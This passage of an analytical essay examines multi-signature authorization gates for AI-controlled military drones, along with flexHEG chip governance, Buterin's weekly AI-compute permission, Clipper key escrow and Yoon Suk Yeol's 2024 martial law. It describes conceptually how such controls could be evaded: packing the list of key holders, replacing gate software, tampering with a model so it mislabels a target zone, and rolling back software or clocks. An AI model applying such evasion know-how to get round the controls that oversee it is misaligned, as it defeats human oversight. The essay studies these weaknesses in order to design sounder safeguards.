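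Of the ten possible trios among five holders, the two-branch rule accepts six. It rejects the trio of executives and the three trios made up of both legislators and one executive. If a president can count on all three executive officers, a 3-of-5 rule releases every illegitimate order. Under the two-branch rule, the president still needs one legislator. At the earlier illustrative 5% chance per person, at least one of the two would sign about 10% of the time. If each holder is available 90% of the time, legitimate orders would get through about 96% of the time under the two-branch rule, compared with 99% under the 3-of-5 rule.

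Another way to depart from one person, one vote is to give some holders more weight, so that a holder with weight two receives two shares. Weights cannot replace separate counts for each branch, however, because they cannot reproduce the two-branch rule. Two executives and one legislator must reach the required total and three executives must not, so a legislator has to weigh more than an executive. But one executive and two legislators must also fall short, so an executive has to weigh more than a legislator, which is a contradiction. Giving different weights to members of the same branch does not help, because the same contradiction then holds for the branches' average weights.

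Every approval rule also determines who can block an order by declining to sign:

| Rule for five holders | Smallest groups that can approve | Smallest groups that can block |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | Any three | Any three |
| Two of three executives and one of two legislators | Two executives with one legislator | Two executives, or both legislators |
| 3-of-5, including the attorney general | The attorney general with any two others | The attorney general alone, or any three others |
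| Minister has weight two, others one, and an order needs four | The minister with any two others, or the other four together | The minister with any one other, or any three others |

The third rule gives the attorney general a veto, and weights can express it. The attorney general holds three shares, the other four officials hold one each, and an order needs five of the seven. The other four together hold only four shares, so they cannot approve an order without the attorney general, who needs at least two of them to approve one.

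An official whose signature is mandatory can veto an order by not signing it, which is more dependable than a veto by objection. Signatures can prove that someone approved an order but not that nobody objected, and an attacker could silence an objector by cutting the connection. The disadvantage is that the order is also blocked when the official is ill or dead, so the office would need a deputy with a key.

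### Replacing holders and refreshing shares

Refreshing the shares helps when officials leave office or when thieves collect shares one at a time over several years. The holders jointly generate a random line that passes through the origin and add its values to their shares. If that line is 5x, the minister's share changes from 10 to 15, the attorney general's from 13 to 6, and the judge's from 16 to 14. The minister's and judge's new shares still produce the secret, 7, because 10 × 15 + 8 × 14 = 262, which is 7 modulo 17. A thief who stole the minister's share before the refresh and the judge's after it would compute 10 × 10 + 8 × 14 = 212, which is 8 modulo 17 instead of 7.

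When the attorney general resigns, the remaining holders can compute a share for the successor, another point on the line, without revealing their own. They can then refresh the shares so that the former official's no longer works with the new ones. Refreshing does not change the secret, so they must all delete their old shares. If the minister keeps one, the minister and the former attorney general can still combine their old shares and recover the secret. No holder can prove to the others that they kept no copy. After a dismissal or a suspected theft, it is therefore safer to create a new key, which means giving the gate a new public key.

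RFC 9591 does not specify refreshing. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, by Brandão and Peralta (2026), gives refreshing more attention. The call invites cryptographers to submit threshold schemes and requires them to discuss how to restore security after some holders have been compromised.

The same flexibility undermines the rule that reconfigurations should be at least as hard to approve as orders. Suppose orders need three of five holders and a change to the list of holders needs four. With a threshold signature, three holders can redistribute the key among people they choose, or lower the threshold to one, and the gate can't detect this because the public key stays the same. Secure devices that refuse to export or redistribute their shares would make this harder, but the rule then depends on whoever builds and controls the devices. With a multisignature, the gate stores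 the list and adds a holder only after checking four signatures.

### When a signer stalls

In FROST, every holder the coordinator picks for a signing session has to finish it. If one goes silent after the first round or sends a malformed partial signature, the session produces no signature and the coordinator must start again. The coordinator can identify who sent a malformed partial signature by checking each one against its sender's public value. Silence is harder to interpret, because the official may have refused, lost the connection or fallen asleep.

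Suppose two of five holders stall deliberately. Only one of the ten possible groups of three can then complete a signature. A coordinator that tried groups at random and waited two minutes for each could waste eighteen minutes before finding the one that works. A coordinator that dropped anyone who didn't respond would fail at most twice, though it might also drop an honest official with a slow connection. Connolly and colleagues point to ROAST, a protocol that runs on top of FROST and lets the honest holders finish despite such disruption.

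They also suggest that a system could exclude misbehaving participants from future sessions. This is reasonable for company servers but dangerous for officials, who are entitled to decline to sign. A president could send a series of objectionable orders, let the dissenters stay silent, and have the software remove them as unreliable. Removing a holder should therefore always count as a reconfiguration.

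A multisignature avoids most of these difficulties because each official can sign independently at any time before the deadline, and one official's failure to sign doesn't invalidate the others' signatures.

### Standards and quantum computers

A powerful enough quantum computer could derive secret keys from public ones in FROST and in most signature schemes now in use. According to Regenscheid (2026), a NIST official, the agency's draft transition plan from November 2024 would deprecate these older signatures after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Forged signatures of this kind threaten a gate only once such a computer exists. But military equipment stays in service for decades, so a drone built now should be able to accept a new type of key.

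Brandão and Peralta note that the planned ban would still allow hybrid schemes, in which an older signature and a quantum-resistant one protect the same message, so a gate could require both signatures. NIST's rules don't cover national security systems, which would include most military drones, so the Pentagon might have to follow a different timetable.

In 2024, NIST standardized ML-DSA, its main quantum-resistant replacement for current signature schemes. An ML-DSA key is much harder to split than the kind FROST uses. The signer produces candidate signatures, discarding any that might reveal something about the key, until one passes. Kao (2026) explains in *TALUS* that this test depends on the secret key. The holders of a split key therefore have to carry out the test together, which takes several rounds of messages in earlier schemes that work with ordinary ML-DSA software. Another approach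 hides the shares behind large amounts of random noise. According to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), it produces signatures of about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the normal size, which ordinary ML-DSA software cannot accept.

NIST has not standardized any of these threshold schemes. On 20 January 2026, it released the final version of its call for specifications, open-source code and test results. These are meant for public analysis, which may inform later recommendations. Teams must first present a preview of their plans. NIST's project page lists 60 entries from three rounds of previews, the last of which ended on 13 October. The entries include FROST and three threshold versions of ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS). The Mithril and TALUS teams report patents or pending patents that may apply to their schemes. The original timetable set a deadline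 of 19 October 2026 for complete submissions and projected a first NIST report around 2027. NIST later said it would confirm the submission deadlines only after the third round, but its page gave no new date after that round ended.

A government that wants quantum-resistant approvals does not have to wait for this process. Officials can each sign with an ordinary ML-DSA key, and the gate can check the signatures one by one. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) puts an ML-DSA signature at 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level, so three total less than 14 kilobytes. Signatures of this size are a burden for a blockchain with many signers, but not for a gate that handles a few grave orders a year.

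## Quorums built into AI chips and software updates

Someone can get around a signature requirement by packing the list of key holders, or by changing the software of the gate or the model. A technician who can replace the gate's software can delete the signature check. Tampering with the model is subtler. If the model drafts the structured text that officials sign, an altered model could place the parliament building inside a zone labelled "industrial estate", and conscientious officials might approve the text.

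An attacker will take whichever route needs the fewest people, so a quorum protects only as well as the easiest way to reconfigure it. At the earlier illustrative 5% chance of misuse per key, a 3-of-5 rule lets through 0.12% of illegitimate orders. If a contractor also has a maintenance key that can update the gate alone, with the same 5% chance of misuse, the figure rises to 5.1%, slightly worse than the 5% for a single key with no quorum.

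A 4-of-5 rule for reconfigurations adds no risk if the same five people hold the keys, because any four who would misuse a reconfiguration include three who could already have approved the order. If a separate panel of five controls reconfigurations, a 3-of-5 rule for that panel doubles the risk to 0.23%, because an attacker can succeed with either panel. A 4-of-5 rule for the separate panel would add 0.003 percentage points.

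But software needs frequent repairs, and if four senior officials had to sign each one, they would soon sign without reading or leave known flaws open for weeks. It makes sense to require stricter approval for updates that change who holds power than for routine maintenance.

### The Update Framework

Software makers have faced this problem for years, because anyone who can forge an update can take over every computer that installs it. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for signing updates, grew out of *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, a 2010 paper by Justin Samuel, Nick Mathewson, Justin Cappos and Roger Dingledine. They assumed that thieves would eventually steal some keys, so they divided the signing among several roles, each with its own keys and threshold. The third column below adapts the four main roles to the drone system.

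| Role | What it signs | Use in the drone system | What a thief with enough of its keys could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and threshold for every role, including its own | Decides who may approve orders and updates | Take over everything |
| Targets | A list of approved files | Approves the model and the gate's software | Approve malicious software, but deliver it only with the snapshot and timestamp keys as well |
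| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the signed lists | Keeps the approved lists consistent with one another | Little without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement naming the latest snapshot | Shows that the gate has current information | Hide new releases for a limited time |

The timestamp key may be needed every day, so it is usually kept on a server connected to the internet, where theft is most likely. Developers need the root keys only rarely and can keep them offline. Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, set up its root role in 2021 with five key holders, at least three of whom had to sign.

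No master key can override the root role. A new root list takes effect only if enough holders on the old list and enough on the new one have signed it. Suppose version 7 of the drone system's list names five officials and requires four signatures. The attorney general resigns, and version 8 names the successor instead. The other four officials appear on both lists, so their signatures satisfy both conditions. Outsiders can't appoint themselves because they would need signatures from holders on the old list. Requiring signatures from holders on the new list as well prevents a copying error from locking everyone out.

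A device that has missed several changes works through them one version at a time. This leaves old equipment exposed to former officials. If a drone's control unit has been in storage since version 7 of the list, four of the officials on that version could sign a false version 8 after leaving office, and the unit could not detect that a genuine one existed. Officials should therefore destroy their keys when they leave, and the armed forces should update stored equipment before relying on it.

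TUF also lets the signers lower the threshold. Version 8 could name a single person and require one signature, and it would be valid with four signatures from the old list and one from the new.

An attacker can also exploit old software. Suppose version 11 of the gate's software had a flaw that let one official's signature count twice, and version 12 fixed it. The signatures on version 11 are still mathematically valid, so a technician might try to reinstall it. But a TUF device stores the version number of the latest signed list it has accepted and rejects older lists, and the current list no longer includes version 11. An attacker could instead withhold version 12, but once the last timestamp statement expires, the device can detect that its information is out of date.

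All of this is in use for ordinary software, but it protects devices whose owners want genuine updates. When the update information expires, a TUF program stops installing updates, but the software already on the machine keeps running. A president who controls the building where the gate runs could have a technician erase the stored version numbers or replace the computer. TUF also requires only a minimum number of signatures for the root role, so requiring signatures from two branches of government would need an addition to the specification.

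### AI chips that enforce rules on their owners

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware for enforcing rules on the machine's owner. The design, called flexHEG, builds on an idea from co-author David Dalrymple and adds two parts to the chips that train and run large AI models. The first is a guarantee processor, a small computer, ideally with a published design, that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can examine the data and instructions passing through and block work that breaks its rules. The second is a secure enclosure around both the guarantee processor and the AI chip. If the enclosure detects tampering, it erases their secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip.

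The proposal is mainly about agreements between states that distrust each other. The chips might block the training of a model above a certain size unless it passed safety tests, for example, or they might only let a government prove how it had used them. The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

For changes to those rules, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short sample program that applies an ordinary k-of-n signature count to each update. The sample does not check version numbers, so an old update with enough signatures would pass again. To prevent this, the paper separately requires the processor to protect against reinstalling old versions.

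An update can change the number of signatures required or the list of signers. Petrie and Aarne suggest that replacing all of the software might need a supermajority, while changing a setting within a fixed range might need fewer signatures. In the drone system, four of five officials might have to approve a new key holder, but three could set the time window for approving orders anywhere between ten minutes and an hour.

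### Who signs, and what happens when they disagree

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour a small group of major states or blocs, all of which must sign every change. If a majority were enough, it could, for instance, slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. The drawback of unanimity is that the state most willing to take risks can refuse every new restriction. Under a k-of-n vote, a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block a change alone. (Aarne and Petrie put the number at n − k, but this is one too few, since two holders cannot block a 3-of-5 rule.)

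In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, each set of rules also expires, for example after three months, and a chip without a valid set stops working, so owners have to install new rules. This would also let any signer pressure the others by refusing to sign, which would eventually shut down everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore allow a smaller group, such as a majority, to extend the current rules when the full group cannot agree on new ones.

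Extensions create a loophole if they need very few signatures. Suppose every state agrees to stricter rules, and one then secretly signs an extension of the old rules for some of its own data centres, where the chips cannot detect that newer rules exist. Requiring a majority for extensions makes this harder, but if there are only three signers, any two could again hold the system hostage. Chips could report which version they are running, although a government might claim that some had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's key in a device that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

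A high threshold would limit this kind of double-dealing among officials too. Any two groups of k people drawn from the same n must share at least 2k − n members. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two conflicting updates can both pass only if at least one official signed both, and under a 4-of-5 rule only if at least three did. If each official signs separately, anyone who obtains both updates can identify which officials signed both.

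Dalrymple's original idea included permanent limits on future rules, so that later signers could not, for example, make chips report on their users. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible for early versions, because someone would have to define such abuses precisely in a bottom layer of software that nobody could update. They also doubt that the people with power over the rules would agree to limit that power. A minimum number of signers is much easier to define than an abuse, so the drone gate could probably have a permanent minimum of three. This would stop four officials from handing control to one person, but they could still hand it to three of that person's allies.

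### Weaknesses of the hardware

The full flexHEG device was still a proposal when the reports appeared in April 2025. Some of the technology it needed was already common, such as chips that accept only signed software, and Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that measures a chip's power use. They estimated that deployment could take two to four years if existing hardware proved easy to adapt. If manufacturers had to build the device into new chips, those chips would take about four to eight years to replace older ones in the most advanced AI work.

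Petrie and Aarne think a nation state could probably defeat the best secure enclosures now available, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. The other risks they list are stolen authorization keys, badly written rules, software flaws, and back doors planted during design or manufacture. A secret breach by one state would be especially dangerous under an agreement with binding rules, because that state could free its own chips from the rules and then veto any update that would help the states still bound by them.

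Putting the device in a weapon would be harder still. Petrie and colleagues raise the possibility of using it to verify how military drones are configured, but say it would be very difficult to ensure that nobody swaps out the chip during a conflict. If a drone worked with any replacement chip, the president could use it without getting any signatures.

The plan also depends on the parties' ability to check on each other. Rival states can send inspectors to the factory, build separate processors that must agree before the device acts, and have their intelligence agencies look for cheating. Within one government, the executive usually owns the data centre, employs its guards and directs the intelligence agencies. A legislature that held a key would therefore need its own technical staff with the right to inspect machines at random, and perhaps a second processor from a supplier the executive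 did not choose.

States that make their own chips can also leave such an agreement gradually by producing ordinary chips, which gives the other states time to react. A president could do much the same by buying drones without the device. The law would therefore have to cover new purchases as well as machines already in service, and someone outside the executive branch would have to count the machines.

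### Permission that expires every week

In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested a much simpler use of signatures as an emergency measure. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if three international bodies sign a new permission every week. All three would have to sign, so any one of them could stop the machines. The proposal appears in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025), a republication of his post "d/acc: one year later", which argues for developing technology in a decentralized way that favours defence.

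According to Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin would choose this plan only if he became convinced that legal liability for AI harms was too weak. He wanted to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if an AI threat started to get out of control. He suggested the plan in a blog post, with no engineering design, and it would need something like flexHEG's enclosure to stop owners from removing the chip.

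The same signatures would work on every trusted chip, because the permission would not name a machine. It might consist of the statement "AI hardware may run until 14 October" and three signatures. The signers could not approve a hospital's computers and exclude a weapons laboratory's, because the laboratory could copy the hospital's permission. Buterin also suggested that the chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, so that the signers could not secretly give them to a few favoured users.

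Petrie and colleagues describe operating licences that can apply to a single device, so whoever issues them can switch off a critic's machines while leaving an ally's running. Buterin's scheme protects users from this favouritism, because a body that wants to punish one country has to shut down everyone, including its own sponsors. But the scheme can't target a single dangerous data centre, and the threat of stopping everything may not be believable when the harm is limited.

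If one permission covered a government's whole drone fleet, the legislature would have to either tolerate abuse in the capital or ground the drones that guard the border. Separate permissions for domestic and border units would avoid this, but only if the hardware could reliably distinguish the two groups. Otherwise, a president could move border drones into the capital. Finer categories would bring back some of the favouritism that Buterin wanted to prevent, because the signers could ground the units loyal to one faction.

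Requiring all three signatures also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each body independently had a 99.9% chance of signing on time each week, the machines would have about a 14% chance of stopping by accident at least once a year. If two signatures were enough, that chance would fall to about 0.02%, but two bodies would have to refuse to sign to pause the machines deliberately.

### Renewing permission or approving each order

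Weekly permissions and signatures on individual orders both block action when officials do nothing, but they control different things:

| | Approval of each order | Permission renewed for one device | Permission renewed for all devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signers decide | Whether this order goes ahead | Whether this machine keeps working | Whether every machine keeps working |
| What happens if they don't sign | The order fails | The machine stops when its permission expires | All the machines stop when the permission expires |
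| What an abusive leader can do meanwhile | Nothing that needs a signature | Anything the machine allows until then | Anything the machines allow until then |
| How the signers could abuse their power | Block a necessary order | Switch off an opponent's machine | Threaten a general shutdown |

Requiring a device to renew its permission to run works well as an off-switch. Petrie and colleagues argue that refusing renewal is the only reliable way to switch a device off remotely, because its owner controls which messages reach it and can block a command to stop. If the owner blocks a renewal, the device stops running. Permissions can arrive by any channel, including a memory stick, so even machines with no internet connection can use them.

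However, the device needs a trustworthy clock, because a technician who can set it back by a week can make last week's permission valid again. The device could count hours of operation instead, but an owner could then save up running time by leaving the machine off. Petrie and Aarne would counter this by requiring reports on the machine's use.

Refusing to renew a permission is too slow a way to stop a coup. If the permission lasts a week and key holders discover an abuse at a random point in that week, the drones keep working for another three and a half days on average. With a three-month permission, the average is about six weeks. Hourly renewals would cut the average delay to half an hour but require 8,760 rounds of signatures a year. Officials would almost certainly automate these, so a signature would no longer show that anyone had checked anything.

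Approving each order avoids this delay but depends on the officials recognizing a bad order when they see it. Suppose the president falsely describes a deployment of drones to the capital as an exercise, and three officials sign. If the order allows the drones to stay for a month, the officials may learn the truth on the second day and have no way to withdraw their approval. If the drones also needed a permission that expired every 24 hours, they would stop by the third day unless the officials renewed it. It therefore seems best to require approval both for each grave order and for its continuation.

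Petrie and colleagues describe a baseline ruleset, a restricted set of functions that remains available when permission lapses. Instead of crashing, a drone could return to base or fly unarmed. The baseline has to be simple because owners may refuse to install fixes to it, and any mistake that lets an unpermitted drone fire could remain for years.

Legislatures already use permissions that lapse. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so its funding must be renewed regularly. Congress could renew the drones' general permission every year in the same way. Like O'Keefe's exceptions, these renewals would be ordinary laws, so they would avoid the objection in *Chadha*. But a drone's gate cannot detect whether Congress has passed a law, so an official would still have to sign the renewal. Because a president could pressure that official to sign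 without a law, the renewal would need several key holders too.

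## Split keys in the United States and countersignature in South Korea

Adding key holders gives little protection if the person they are meant to restrain can direct or frighten all of them. The United States and South Korea have each divided a power among officials and met this problem in different forms. In 1993 the United States announced an encryption chip whose decryption keys it planned to split between two federal agencies, so that neither could unlock a device alone. South Korea's constitution requires ministers to countersign the president's acts, but on 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers into parliament without those signatures.

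### Splitting the key to a wiretap

The Clipper chip encrypted telephone calls, faxes and data sent over telephone lines. The government wanted to offer strong encryption without losing its ability to listen in under a lawful wiretap. It planned to keep a copy of each chip's device key, a secret number built into the chip that could unlock anything the chip had encrypted. This arrangement is called key escrow. According to a NIST fact sheet (1994), the White House announced on 16 April 1993 that the president had approved a directive on key escrow. Under the directive, the Commerce Department was to start writing standards for using such chips in federal systems that handled sensitive but unclassified information.

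The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) describes each device key as an 80-bit number with two components, and says that having one component makes decryption no easier than having neither. Each component was also 80 bits long, according to a NIST report. To split a key this way, a computer picks the first component at random and compares it with the key bit by bit. The second component gets a 0 where the two match and a 1 where they differ. For the four-bit key 1011 and the random component 0110, the second component is 1101. Comparing the two components in the same way gives back the key, 1011.

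Like a single share in Shamir's method, 0110 alone reveals nothing about the key. Cutting the 80-bit key into two 40-bit halves would have been much weaker, because a thief with one half would have had to try only about a trillion possibilities for the other, instead of about a trillion trillion for the whole key.

Clipper used a 2-of-2 rule, with no spare key holder. Under the earlier illustrative figures, both key components would be open to misuse 0.25% of the time, and both agencies would be available 81% of the time. That availability would be poor for launching drones in response to an attack, but most wiretaps can wait a few hours.

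### How investigators would obtain both components

Each encrypted call carried an extra field for investigators. According to NIST, the field contained the key for that call, encrypted with the device key, and the whole field was encrypted again with a "family key" shared by many chips. Investigators could use the family key to identify the chip that had made the call, but they needed the device key to decrypt the call itself.

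They then had to send both agencies a written request naming the agency and people responsible, certifying that they were conducting a lawful wiretap, giving its legal basis and duration, and specifying the chip's serial number. A lawyer working on the investigation also had to assure the agencies that the wiretap was validly authorized. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention sending them the court order, so the agencies would apparently have relied on the word of the people asking.

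Each agency then sent its component to the investigators, whose decryption device combined the two. After that, the split gave no protection because Clipper, unlike FROST, rebuilt the whole key. That key could decrypt every call the chip had ever encrypted, including calls outside the dates of the wiretap. The department promised that the device would lose its ability to decrypt when the authorization ended, so the time limit depended on the device and whoever controlled it.

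### Two agencies under one president

On 4 February 1994 Attorney General Janet Reno named the two key holders: NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division. Both were in the executive branch, under Cabinet secretaries whom the president could dismiss. The Justice Department, which would monitor compliance, and the FBI, which was likely to request many of the keys, answered to the same president. A president who wanted to listen to an opponent's calls could have put pressure on every office involved in releasing the key.

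Civil liberties groups objected. In *Alert–Admin. names escrow agents, no compromise on Clipper* (1994), the Electronic Frontier Foundation accused the White House of favouring Cold War security and law enforcement interests over privacy. It complained that the administration was "not backing down" on Clipper, key escrow or its selection of the key holders.

The government defended its choice mainly by arguing that the two agencies were competent. The Justice Department said they could protect sensitive information and respond quickly when investigators came across encryption. It also pointed to the strict release procedures and stressed that the rules for obtaining a wiretap had not changed.

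This addresses theft and carelessness well, but not pressure from above. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a president orders both agencies to cooperate in an illegal wiretap and they comply. The chance of wrongful release then rises from 0.25% to about 1.2%, and better vaults cannot bring it below 1%. Giving one component to a court would have helped more. Judges already authorize wiretaps, so a court could have released its component with the warrant, which would have raised fewer constitutional doubts than giving a judge a key to military drones.

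### Why the programme ended

According to the Federal Register notice (1994) that adopted the standard, nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed it. Commenters objected to the secret encryption method, the restrictions on software versions, the effect on American companies' competitiveness and the lack of procedures for storing the keys, among other things. In a NIST press release, deputy director Raymond Kammer replied that many critics had misunderstood or doubted the promise that the standard would be voluntary.

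Their doubts were understandable. In a written question to NIST, the Senate noted that the government wanted key escrow to become the de facto standard while assuring industry that it was voluntary. Later in 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access.

Because the standard was voluntary, buyers could choose encryption to which the government held no key, including free software and foreign products. Few people bought Clipper devices. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore told a member of Congress that a future system for computer networks should allow private key holders as an option, which partly met the objection to the two agencies. By 1995 NIST was inviting companies to a workshop on new key escrow standards and expected to revise the existing one. These plans did not win broad support either, and the government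 formally withdrew the Clipper standard in 2015.

The programme was too small to show how the two agencies would have behaved under pressure from a president. It does show that people avoid this kind of lock when they can, and a president might do the same by buying drones without a gate.

### South Korea's countersignature rule

Article 82 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* requires the president's acts under law to be in writing and countersigned by the prime minister and the ministers concerned. It adds: "The same shall apply to military affairs." Article 77 allows martial law only when a war, armed conflict or similar emergency makes it necessary to mobilize the armed forces. The State Council, South Korea's cabinet, must deliberate before the president declares martial law, and the president must lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demand it.

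Deliberation lets ministers object, but the president chairs the meeting and, on the usual reading, does not have to follow their advice. Countersignature is closer to a multisignature, because every named official must sign and any of them can refuse. The Assembly's power works like a 151-of-300 rule for withdrawing permission after the president has acted.

The countersigning ministers depend on the president for their jobs, much as Clipper's two agencies did. The prime minister is slightly more independent, since the president needs the Assembly's consent to appoint one, but not to dismiss one.

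### The night of 3 December 2024

Yoon called 11 Cabinet members to his office shortly before the declaration, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). He failed to call nine others or told them too late. Several of those present, including Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, have testified that Yoon told them his decision without asking for their views. This testimony helped the ministers' own defence, but the Constitutional Court made a similar finding. According to the English text of the verdict in The Korea Herald's *SPECIAL NOTE*, Yoon briefly explained his purpose to Han and nine other ministers without giving details or letting them state their opinions.

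Yoon went on television as soon as enough ministers had arrived for a valid meeting. *South Korea's Impeachment Tests* (Kwak 2025) gives the time of the declaration as 10:29 p.m. The translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025) shows that neither Han nor the ministers concerned had countersigned the proclamation.

Soldiers and police acted on Yoon's orders despite the missing signatures. Yoon ordered the defence minister to send troops to the National Assembly, and soldiers arrived by helicopter, broke windows and entered the main building. Yoon told the head of the army's special warfare command and others to break down the doors and drag out the lawmakers before enough had gathered to vote. He also called the national police chief six times, and the police sealed off the grounds. The defence minister had military counterintelligence look for 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker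 and party leaders, so it could arrest them if necessary. Other troops went to the National Election Commission, where they took the phones of staff on duty and filmed the computer systems.

Protesters gathered outside the Assembly, and some lawmakers climbed over its walls to get in. At about 1 a.m. all 190 members present voted to demand an end to martial law, more than the 151 needed. Yoon's Cabinet lifted it before dawn. The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to the resistance of citizens and to the "passive performance of duties by the military and police". Kwak also calls the troops' response hesitant and lukewarm, and credits cooperation between the parties.

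Some signatures came later. The Associated Press reports that the courts found Yoon guilty of falsifying the official proclamation to hide the missing procedure, and then destroying it. A backdated document might have misled an investigator, but a signature that arrives two days later would not have gotten him past an authorization gate, which requires signatures before the troops move.

### What the courts decided

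The eight justices of the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. They found that no emergency had justified martial law, since disputes over impeachments and the budget had ordinary constitutional remedies. They also found that no real deliberation had taken place and that the required signatures were missing. Yoon had also failed, they found, to notify the Assembly promptly or to announce when and where martial law applied and who would command it. In *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, Hong highlights the court's rejection of Yoon's claim that he had declared martial law only to warn the opposition. The court held that the law does not recognize this as a purpose of martial law.

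Several criminal cases were still open in early December 2026. In February a district court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. According to Mediafax's *Un procuror cere pedeapsa cu moartea pentru fostul președinte sud-coreean*, the court found that he meant to take over the legislature, arrest opponents and rule unchecked for a considerable time. Yoon has appealed, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. UA.News' *Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* gives 26 January 2027 as the appeal ruling date. On 9 July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence against Yoon for violating ministers' right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation and using his security service to resist arrest.

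Han's case bears most directly on whether a minister would have used a veto. A trial court sentenced him to 23 years in prison, partly because it thought he had a duty to stop the declaration, and an appeals court reduced this to 15. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court sent part of the case back. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* reports that the majority did not think Han's proposal to convene the Cabinet proved that he meant to help Yoon, reasoning that the meeting could not have constrained Yoon and was little more than a formality. Three justices dissented, arguing that Han foresaw that the meeting would serve as a pretext and did nothing to prevent martial law.

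### Cryptographic enforcement and legal rules

Splitting Clipper's keys would have stopped a Treasury official from decrypting a call alone, even if no law forbade it. South Korea's constitution required countersignatures, but soldiers could carry out an order without them as easily as one with them. The Assembly's vote was the formal check that worked that night.

| | Clipper's split key | Ministers' countersignature | National Assembly's vote |
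|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | Two federal agencies | The prime minister and the ministers concerned | 151 of 300 members |
| Who could remove them | The president, through the Cabinet | The president | Voters, at an election |
| What happened if they did not agree | Investigators could not decrypt the call | The order went ahead anyway | Martial law stayed in force |
| Main weakness | One president could direct both agencies | Nothing checked for the signatures | Soldiers could keep members out of the chamber |

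Yoon did not control the Assembly, so he tried to prevent it from meeting. This tactic made sense because members had to vote to stop him. If he had needed their votes to begin, locking them out would have blocked his own order.

A gate could use this difference by making approval for a domestic deployment expire after six hours unless a majority of the Assembly signed an extension. A president who shut members out or cut their telephone lines would then end the deployment. Members could sign from anywhere, without having to enter the Assembly building. The same rule could leave the country defenceless if a foreign attack scattered its parliament, so it would need an emergency procedure.

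### Would a gate have stopped Yoon?

Imagine that Yoon had commanded armed drones instead of soldiers, and that an authorization gate required signatures from the prime minister and the defence minister, in the spirit of Article 82. With everything else as it was, the drones would have stayed on the ground at 10:29 p.m., because no countersigned order existed. The gate would also have rejected the order for lacking a place, a time and a commander, if the structured text required them. (Those gaps would have been easy to fill, however.)

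But Yoon acted without signatures in a system that let him. If he had needed them, he might have obtained them weeks earlier under some pretext, or appointed more compliant ministers. Prosecutors accuse him of ordering drone flights over North Korea in October 2024 to raise tensions and create grounds for martial law. A lower court sentenced him to 30 years in that case, and he is appealing. His lawyers say the flights were a response to North Korean balloons carrying rubbish. If the accusation is true, it shows how a president could give key holders an honest reason to sign by provoking a crisis.

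The defence minister took part in the operation, so his signature would have given no protection. The outcome would have depended on Han, and the evidence about him is mixed. When the Constitutional Court rejected his impeachment in March 2025, six justices found no evidence that he had proposed the Cabinet meeting to legitimize martial law, according to Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Han Deok-su Impeachment*. But *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (News, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court upheld convictions over his later attempt to collect ministers' signatures on a martial law document. Someone willing to do that might also have signed beforehand, but he might equally have refused if he had known that his signature would send in the troops.

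If the prime minister had refused, Yoon could have dismissed him. A deputy prime minister, whom the president appoints without the Assembly's consent, would then have stood in. If the key belonged to the office, the deputy would inherit it within minutes. This kind of reconfiguration would therefore have to require signatures from people outside the Cabinet.

The signature requirement would also have stopped only the machines subject to it. Yoon telephoned the police chief, and police officers blocked the Assembly's gates. A government with both drones and loyal police could use the police for whatever the requirement blocked the drones from doing, although it would again need thousands of people to cooperate.

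The soldiers' reluctance mattered at least as much as the missing signatures. About two and a half hours passed between the declaration and the vote, and determined troops could probably have emptied the chamber in that time. Forethought thinks the commanders who refused orders probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Drones that followed instructions could have blocked every entrance within minutes.

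For this reason, requiring ministers to sign orders to drones might protect a country less well than reluctant soldiers do. Suppose that, under pressure from a president, the ministers would sign an unlawful order half the time and soldiers would fully carry it out one time in five. Obedient drones would then carry out the order 50% of the time with the signature requirement, compared with 20% for soldiers without it. Soldiers with the requirement would do so 10% of the time, if the two chances are independent. These figures are invented, but the drones would be the weaker protection whenever a few ministers are easier to pressure than an army. Training the drones' AI to refuse clearly unlawful orders could make up some of the difference.

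### Choosing independent key holders

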